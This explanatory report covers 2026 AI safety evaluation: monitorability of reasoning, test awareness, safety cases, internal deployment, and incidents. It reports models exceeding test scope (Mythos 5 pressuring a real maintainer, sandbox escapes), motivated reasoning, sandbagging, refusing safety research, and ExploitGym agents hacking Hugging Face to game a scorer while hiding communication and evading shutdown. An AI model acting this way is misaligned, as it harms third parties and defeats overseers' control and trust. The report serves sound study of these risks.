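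For reasoning models, the written reasoning, or chain of thought, can serve as a second check. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes this reasoning as useful but fragile evidence that technical and commercial pressures could take away. If a developer also grades the reasoning, the model may learn to write what graders like, which is weaker evidence of why it acts as it does. The forum doesn't rule out such grading, because grading each step of a model's work might make the model safer overall, and future research could show that this is worth some loss of evidence.

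In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that its training had put grading pressure on its models' reasoning, and had done so quite a lot, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The reasoning isn't necessarily misleading as a result, but a lack of warning signs in it becomes weaker evidence that the model is safe.

### What a model answers and what it does

Developers can easily check whether a model understands a rule by asking it. An incident in July 2026 led to an unusually careful test of how reliable the answers are.

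The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against cybersecurity misuse. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) notes that nobody was harmed. The model had described the people it was targeting as simulated characters in the exercise.

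That could have been an honest mistake, so Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested how the model would act with better information. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. From each version, they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. A simulator without internet access supplied all the responses, so the model could not reach anyone this time.

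After about four additions, on average, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Yet it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

A developer who had only asked the model questions would have correctly concluded that it understood the rule, but would have been wrong to infer that it would follow the rule. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They could not test this explanation properly because they had little information about how Anthropic trained the model.

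The gap appeared in six of the seven models in this experiment, and the exception was Claude Opus 5.5. The six, four Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often attacked in situations where they answered that doing so would harm real people. But the result depends on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models, all from Anthropic.

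Mythos 5 sometimes concluded that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although a human programmer who uses such an assistant would leave the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and all the ones they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 used these arguments more than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this a form of motivated reasoning, probably driven by a tendency to complete the task. Such reasoning weakens a developer's other checks, because a monitor that reads it may accept the bad argument too.

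Other faults also appear only in particular settings. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe high-stakes simulations in which AI agents covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud or mislabelled records to influence later events. These scenarios were artificial, and they don't show how often models do this in ordinary use. But a developer can test for a fault only in settings it has thought of.

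Developers can fail to notice even a fault that has already occurred. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had reached the real internet and broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search found three incidents but missed a set of records. In August, the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

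### When a model suspects a test

A model has evaluation awareness when it recognises that it is probably in a test. If it behaves well only when it suspects it is in a test, it can pass every test it recognises.

The second part of the investigation by Järviniemi and colleagues shows how hard this makes results to interpret. They put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a clearly stated target and a history of failed attempts. They measured how often the models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and examined why models held back.

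| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
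| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 have the same perfect score, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail. A more capable model with the same tendencies might not have held back. This may partly explain why the attack rate rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra.

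Anthropic's models seem to have improved greatly, from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. However, Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, whereas the newer Claude models did so much more often. The improvement could come from better training or from a greater ability to recognize tests. Järviniemi and colleagues could not separate the two, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about which of them matters.

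Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated. If it attacked because it thought nobody could get hurt, its 32% attack rate overstates the danger. The researchers still advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence, because models sometimes believe they are in a simulation when they aren't. Mythos 5 made this mistake in July while attacking real people.

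The newest models suspect tests even more often. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that in one of UK AISI's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs. Suppose a model misbehaved in none of 1,000 test runs. If it treated the tests like real use, the developer could be fairly confident that it misbehaves less than 0.3% of the time. But if it suspected a test in 960 of those runs, only 40 would show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and 40 runs without misbehaviour are compatible with a rate as high as 7%.

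That calculation is a worst case, because a model may suspect it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would. Anthropic has tried to measure how often the suspicion changes behavior. Its investigators use tools that read some of a model's internal states, and a judge then scores each test record for whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. Scores reached the threshold in 43% of records for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

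These figures come from the system card, as reported in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The post's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how evaluation awareness affects behaviour, so a reader can't tell whether it makes Mythos 5.2 look better or worse, or by how much. In its guidance for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If Claude followed this perfectly, awareness wouldn't matter, but a developer can't confirm that it does with tests the model recognises.

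### Not knowing what the model can do

A developer can also underestimate a model's abilities. Researchers try to find out the most a model can do, a process called capability elicitation. A test result is usually a lower limit, because the model might do better with more time, clearer instructions or better tools.

Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. A developer that lets it try ten times has a 60% chance of seeing no success and may conclude that the model can't do the task. Someone who lets it try 100 times has a 99% chance of seeing at least one success. Standard tests limit how much computing an agent can use, and UK AISI has found that raising those limits changes how capable models appear and how fast the frontier seems to move. UK AISI has also measured the length of hacking tasks that models can complete on their own. That length was doubling every few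 months, and recent models then exceeded the trend.

Capabilities can also surprise people who are trying to contain or measure them. In April 2026, UK AISI ran the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what software can access. The institute had tried to hide its identity, but the agent identified it by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. None of this was harmful, but a tester might easily have assumed that an agent in a sandbox would not know who was testing it.

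Developers rely on a model's written reasoning, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from UK AISI, reports that many of the properties that make a model possible to monitor are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. Earlier models solved problems that would take a strong competition student about six minutes. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40, as 凤凰网 reports. The more a model can work out without writing it down, the less a developer learns from reading what it writes.

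A model might also do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, and the developer could then believe it is safer than it is. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of UK AISI research from December 2025, reports that models can sometimes sandbag when told to, but that there was no evidence at that time of them doing so spontaneously. The institute has since also found models cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability, which can make a model look more capable than it is.

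Developers also run out of tests that are hard enough. Once a model solves nearly everything on a test, its score can't show whether it is slightly or vastly better than its predecessor. In early 2026, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy were too easy for Claude Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to judge that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had not adequately supported this judgement.

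METR later got much more access to Anthropic's non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July had been low. But even with this access, and months later, it thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July.

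### A real argument that the risk is low

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. One of the most detailed public examples for misalignment is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August. The report mainly concerns Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, which Anthropic has no plans to release. The company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

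The argument has eight claims, which in plain words are:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they could use covertly.
2. The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is low.
3. It is very unlikely that the models have severe misalignment that is pervasive, meaning present across their behaviour, and that Anthropic has missed.
4. The expected harm from severe hidden misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low.
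5. If known or context-dependent misalignment did threaten a catastrophe, safeguards would be likely to prevent it.
6. If hidden pervasive misalignment threatened one, safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent it.
7. Anthropic has thought of enough of the ways in which things could go wrong.
8. The risk that someone deliberately engineered a misaligned model is low.

Each claim serves as a backup for the others. If the company has missed pervasive misalignment, it can still hope that the model can't do serious damage or that safeguards would stop it.

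Anthropic offers four lines of support for its claim that hidden pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Its experience with earlier models and its alignment tests each suggest that such misalignment is unlikely. Its experiments with training processes designed to be adversarial and its review of how it trained these particular models each suggest that it is somewhat unlikely. None of the four supports "very unlikely" alone, so the claim depends on combining them.

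Anthropic lists four ways it might be wrong. The models might have stronger covert abilities than it thinks. Their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger, which would make experience with earlier models a poor guide. Evaluation awareness might be more common than it thinks. Some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this argument for METR. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but removed nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and much less because of alignment training or safeguards. They thought the report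 fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that "very unlikely" means a 3% chance of hidden pervasive misalignment, and that "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance that safeguards would prevent the resulting catastrophe. Then there is a 1.2% chance that the model is misaligned and the safeguards would fail. If a misaligned model had a one in 100 chance of being able to cause a catastrophe and trying to, the overall risk would be 0.012%. If its successor had a one in two chance, the risk would be 0.6%, fifty times higher, even if Anthropic's tests and safeguards were just as good as before.

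Safety assessments have for some time relied heavily on the argument that a model's abilities are limited, but this argument goes out of date as models improve. In a 2025 review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was low, partly because of the model's limited abilities, even though METR thought the model could be doing significant misaligned reasoning that the tests would not reveal. Anthropic judged the risk from a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, to be very low but higher than for its predecessors, and warned that it would need to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low.

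### Do several imperfect tests add up?

The tests in this section are still useful, although each has a known weakness. In the experiments in *Monitoring Monitorability*, reading a model's reasoning caught more misbehaviour than watching only its actions, and frontier models were generally, though not perfectly, possible to monitor in this way. The UK institute's tests exposed Mythos 5's behaviour. Tests can also give some reassurance. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) examined whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants inside an AI company. It found no confirmed case, although two of the models often refused to help with the research.

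Several such results together can be strong evidence, even if no single test is reliable. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is dangerously misaligned, and that an aligned model always passes its tests while a misaligned one has a 50% chance of passing each. The developer's estimate should fall to about 11% after one pass and, if the tests' errors are independent, to about 1.5% after four.

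The weak point is the assumption that the tests are independent. Suppose instead that 30% of misaligned models recognise tests and pass all of them, while the rest pass each test only 29% of the time. Each test still catches half of the misaligned models. But after a model passes four tests, the developer should put the probability that it is misaligned at about 7%, and more tests of the same kind could never bring that much lower, because the models that recognise tests would pass those too.

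Little is known about whether real tests are more like the first case or the second. It helps that Anthropic's four lines of support differ somewhat in kind. Evidence about how a model was trained doesn't depend on how the model behaves in a test, and researchers can build deliberately misaligned models to check whether the usual tests would catch them. But a model that had learned to hide a fault might also resemble earlier models, which the company judged safe partly by similar tests. In the example, passing a fifth test of the same kind would lower the suspicion that the model is misaligned from 7.1% to 7.0%. Passing a test that caught half of all misaligned models, including half of those that recognise the other tests, would lower it to 3.7%.

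## Is safety research falling behind capabilities?

Tests and safeguards that work on today's models may not work on the next ones, so safety research has to keep pace with them. It could fall behind because it has too few people and too little money, because it progresses more slowly than capabilities research, or because its methods stop working on stronger systems. The size of the field alone doesn't determine how fast it progresses or whether its methods work.

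### People and money

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a research group at Georgetown University, estimated that about 2% of AI papers from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety. The figure is old and leaves out work that companies keep private. It also depends on what counts as safety research, since a method that makes a model follow instructions reduces some risks and improves the product.

Companies rarely publish the share of their staff or spending that goes to safety. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, but gives no number. In November 2026, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work. According to Rojas, they came from pre-training, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and inference (running finished models). The move shifts staff from capabilities research to safety research, but how much it changes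 the balance depends on how many people remain in capabilities research.

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published experts' grades for seven AI developers. Anthropic had the best overall grade, a C+, and no company got more than a D for its plans to keep AI under control once it matches or surpasses people. The grades are more than a year old, and the institute favours slower development, but they suggest that the companies were weakest at preparing for stronger systems.

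### How fast capabilities are growing

The best-known measure of capabilities is METR's time horizon, introduced by Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model on each task several times and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve puts the model's chance of success at 50%. The horizon measures difficulty rather than the model's working time, since a model that succeeds at a two-hour task usually finishes it much faster than a person would.

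Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Another year at this pace would bring them to about 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks.

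The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human completion times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

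A tenfold longer time horizon also doesn't mean a tenfold more capable model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours.

METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks are tidier than real jobs, and that the people it times know as little about the project as a new employee would. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this makes the trend misleading. He compares estimates based on METR's measure with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

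Even so, AI seems to be speeding up research. METR studied this inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders can't fully check these estimates because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

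Anthropic had reported in September that its own measures did not show a sustained doubling of its pace due to AI. METR's estimate is compatible with this, since Lifland and colleagues calculate that it implies a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone.

### Why alignment has no comparable measure

METR can measure a time horizon because its tasks have checkable answers and can all be placed on one scale by how long they take people. Alignment is harder to measure because nobody can list all the situations in which a model might misbehave. It also has no such scale, since there is no obvious way to say how many small lies are as bad as one attempt to steal data.

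Passing a test is also stronger evidence of capability than of alignment. A model that solves a hard programming problem without cheating must have been able to solve it, whereas one that behaves well in a test may be aligned or may have recognised that it was being tested.

Developers therefore judge alignment by combining many kinds of evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data in all its main risk categories and then decides by impression. In biology, for example, he wants to know what score would have put the model in a higher category. He still thinks most of the decisions are good and tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is low.

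Progress is easier to count in computer security than in AI safety research because engineers can agree on when a security problem is fixed. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), though that total does not show how many remain.

### Evidence that alignment is improving

The clearest improvement is in particular kinds of bad behaviour. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and recorded how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Claude Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. These figures date from the release described in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). UK AISI's simulated hacking exercises showed a similar fall between Mythos 5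 and its successors.

The fall from 39% to 3.3% is too large to be chance, and it shows that developers can greatly reduce a fault once they know about it. The further fall to 3.1% means very little, because if each model had faced 1,000 scenarios, the difference would be 33 cases against 31.

These rates do not cover faults that nobody has thought to test for. Anthropic had strong reason to work on this fault after its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The newer models also more often suspect that they are being tested, which may explain some of the improvement. Because Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox, the rates do not show how often a model would escape from a normal one.

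Other measures have moved in both directions. Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 handled conversations about biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but handled conversations about tracking and surveillance worse. When acting as an agent, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. These results concern misuse, but they show that a fall in one rate doesn't mean a model is safer overall.

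Total harm can rise even as the rate of bad behaviour falls. Suppose the rate falls to a twelfth, as it roughly did between Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5. If AI agents meanwhile do 20 times as many tasks, and each incident does twice as much damage because the agents have more access, total harm more than triples. To prevent this, safety research has to lower the rate fast enough to offset the growth in both use and damage per incident, and test scores alone don't show whether it is doing so.

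The most direct evidence that safety is behind capabilities is Anthropic's decision to delay its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the next generation would require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". The company judged that its methods were not yet good enough for the model it was about to train, though it did not say that its current models were unsafe. A lag between safety methods and the next model is the kind that matters most for the deployment premise. According to Yicai, Anthropic will wait longer if it has not reached the standard by January.

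### Can AI do the safety research?

Many developers hope to use AI to close the gap. Thousands of copies of a model could work at once, running experiments, searching other models for hidden faults and testing new training methods, without the years it takes to train human researchers. Amodei expects well-built AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against carelessly built ones.

The same systems also speed up research on capabilities. Suppose aligning a superhuman system would take ten years of research at today's pace, and developers could build one in four years. The table shows how different speed-ups would change these times.

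| Speed-up from AI | Safety research finishes after | Developers can build the system after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 4 years |
| Both kinds of research go twice as fast | 5 years | 2 years |
| Safety 1.5 times as fast, capabilities 3 times | 6.7 years | 1.3 years |
| Safety 5 times as fast, capabilities twice | 2 years | 2 years |

Speeding up safety research and capabilities equally shortens the wait without putting safety ahead. In this example, AI has to help safety research two and a half times as much as it helps capabilities.

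Current evidence suggests that AI progress may help capabilities research more than safety research. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these subjects automatically, which makes it easier to train models on them. Much capabilities research is also easy to check, since a researcher can quickly see whether a change made a model score higher or run faster. Safety researchers, however, often have to judge whether they are asking the right question, or whether a good result means what it seems to mean.

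METR tested this kind of judgment directly in its November update by asking models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so this weakness may not last.

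Developers can choose to use their models more for safety research than for capabilities research. Anthropic is trying a small version of this. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on improving future models. The wait applies only to capabilities research, so safety researchers could use the model first. A much longer wait would give them a larger head start, but it would also delay the company's capabilities research further.

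### Models that check their successors

If developers can't verify that a model is aligned, they can't fully rely on its judgment that the next one is. The model might miss its successor's faults because it shares them, or conceal them to serve a hidden aim. If each generation had a 5% chance of letting a serious fault through in the next, the chance of at least one getting through over ten generations would be about 40%. AI that speeds up its own development would also go through those ten generations sooner.

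Developers already use models in this way to some extent. Anthropic's August risk report includes Claude's review of the company's risk assessment. The report also considers "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model does slightly worse work than it could across many tasks. Such sandbagging would be especially hard to notice in safety research, where slow progress is normal. Anthropic thinks safeguards would probably keep it from causing a catastrophe, at least if the misalignment is already known or appears only in some contexts.

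People do not have to trust a model if they can check its work. A computer can verify a mathematical proof whoever wrote it, and researchers can rerun an experiment. They can also review a newer model's work with an older, weaker model that they trust more, or compare answers from different companies' models. These precautions make automated safety research much more promising where the results are easy to verify. They help less with the open-ended judgments on which METR's models did badly, and a weaker reviewer may miss a subtle fault.

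### How much more time would be enough?

Amodei's claim that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk depends on what researchers would do with that time. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have taught researchers little about alignment. Today's models do both, so he expects each month of work on them to teach researchers far more.

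The AI Futures Project disagrees. Lifland writes that the group does not think researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI. The group estimates that making the risk very small would take many years, even with help from AI, although Lifland calls the companies' plans for such help "nebulous".

Part of the disagreement may be about how low the risk needs to be. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and safety research halves it every year. It would fall to 5% after two years, and reaching 0.1% would take almost eight. Both estimates of the time needed could then be right, one for a much lower risk and the other for a very low one. But Amodei also writes in his second essay that the right choices can make the risks very small, and Lifland takes him to mean that slowing down within the United States would probably be enough for that.

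Neither side has shown how fast the risk would fall. METR can calculate a doubling time for capabilities, but researchers have no measure of alignment from which to calculate a halving time for the risk. Several years of steady progress could give false confidence if important methods fail suddenly in stronger models, but one year might be enough if a breakthrough lets researchers read a model's aims directly.

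The time left for safety research may also be short. Lifland and colleagues all now forecast that AI able to replace a company's best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. One or two extra years would at least double the time left before then. But Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days, because the company's other research continues.

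## Could a catastrophe come before any public release?

Safety research has even less time if developers need its results before a model first acts, rather than before its release. A frontier model begins to act during training, when developers give it tasks to carry out with tools, such as running code or searching files. They later test it on harder tasks, often with safeguards switched off, and may use it for their own programming and research for months before anyone outside the company can.

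### How internal deployment differs

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025) that the most advanced AI systems will always exist first inside the companies that develop them, and that some may never be released. The researchers work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They describe three ways internal deployment can differ from a public release.

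The system a company uses internally may differ from the one it releases. Staff may use a model before it has been fully tested, or use a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse harmful requests. Safeguards often make a model less capable, so companies face pressure to loosen them for internal work. They also have less reason to fix faults that no customer will see. An internal system may also have much more access. It could read the company's secret methods and write and run code, including the code that trains its successor or monitors its own behaviour.

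Internal deployment also differs in who can use the system, which Stix and colleagues call privileged access. Access could be given to the whole company, a few teams, a handful of leaders, or other AI systems with no person involved. Limiting access makes misuse less likely, but it also means fewer people know what the system can do and what it is being used for.

Whether a catastrophe could come before public release also depends on what the system is used for. It might answer questions, do part of someone's job, or work independently in place of a whole team. The most valuable use is likely to be AI research. A company that expects to win the AI race this way may earn more by keeping its best system from competitors than by selling it.

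Stix and colleagues worry about two outcomes. In one, a few people who control a very capable internal system gain enough power to threaten democracy without outsiders noticing. In the other, the system secretly pursues a misaligned aim while doing AI research. It could gather computing power, weaken the tools that monitor it and influence the next model. Research might meanwhile become too fast for people to follow.

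Much of this was speculation in 2025, as the researchers acknowledged, because companies disclosed little about their internal use of AI. It is less speculative now. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

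Outsiders also have less chance to catch a mistake when a system is used only inside a company. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), companies often improve a released system when its problems become public, but nothing comparable happens with internal systems, and most legal duties begin only at release.

The timing of tests therefore matters. Suppose a company uses a model internally for six months and then sells it for twelve, and a dangerous model is equally likely to cause a disaster in any of those months. A test before release that catches nine out of ten dangerous models would remove only 60% of the risk, because it comes after the six months of internal use. The same test before internal use would remove 90%. Neither test would prevent a disaster during training or during the test itself.

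### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each of the test's 898 tasks, an agent (a copy of a model working on its own with software tools) had to use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a hidden code called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability.

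The tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of these were probably impossible. Most of the agents involved in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. It was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest, about 5%, were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

The trouble had started two months earlier, in May, when agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software. Some agents reached the internet. One of OpenAI's teams noticed this late that month. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the service as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 4 July, the agents' heavy activity crashed the service,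 and OpenAI found that they had gained administrator control of it. The company repaired the flaw they had used and rebuilt the service, which also erased the messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July, before the leaders handling the incident understood how significant the agents' communication was.

Three outside researchers then investigated the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They examined about 1,300 records of agents' work during six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

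OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents. On 8 July, one stuck on an impossible task left a message asking for ideas, and others found it. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and one agent coordinated hundreds of others. On 11 July, they began breaking into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, hoping to learn more about the test. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 active on the message board as it grew, more than 90% quickly joined.

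Many of the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems had already worked out how to calculate their flags. But they had read about ExploitGym online and believed that an automatic scorer would check how they got the answer. They broke in to find out how the scorer worked, so that they could make a cheat look like an honest solution. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed just by submitting the flags.

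Many agents noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One agent decided not to take part, and another persuaded a fellow agent not to email a real person for access to data. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only three to six that considered alerting anyone. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others.

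The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure. They took credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into a customer's application on the cloud service Modal. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, although most of the important ones had already stopped, probably because an unrelated process had ended their runs. It announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer checking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, OpenAI staff began investigating after an alert about unusual activity in their own systems, which the agents were also attacking. They connected the two cases on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face had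 ended. OpenAI disclosed its involvement the next day.

OpenAI then searched its training records and found that agents had increasingly cheated and probed their surroundings in one of the training runs that produced the research model. Training had sometimes rewarded this, so the problem began before the hacking test. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses in its products, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in early experiments. This supports Apollo's concern that a model can be much less restrained inside a company than outside it.

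The agents' motives are less certain than their actions. The records were too long for people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse them. They could not rule out that the copies had lied. The findings on the number of servers and the stolen code do not depend on that analysis.

### Another escape in September

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model still in training reached an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question, although it was supposed to be offline. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

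OpenAI described the incident as less severe than earlier ones, according to *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (吴, 2026), but still paused training of its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the security improvements the company had made after July had proved insufficient. Detection was much faster than in July, when the agents had used the internet for about eleven days before the decisive alert. Stopping the system was still slow, even though the company knew what to look for.

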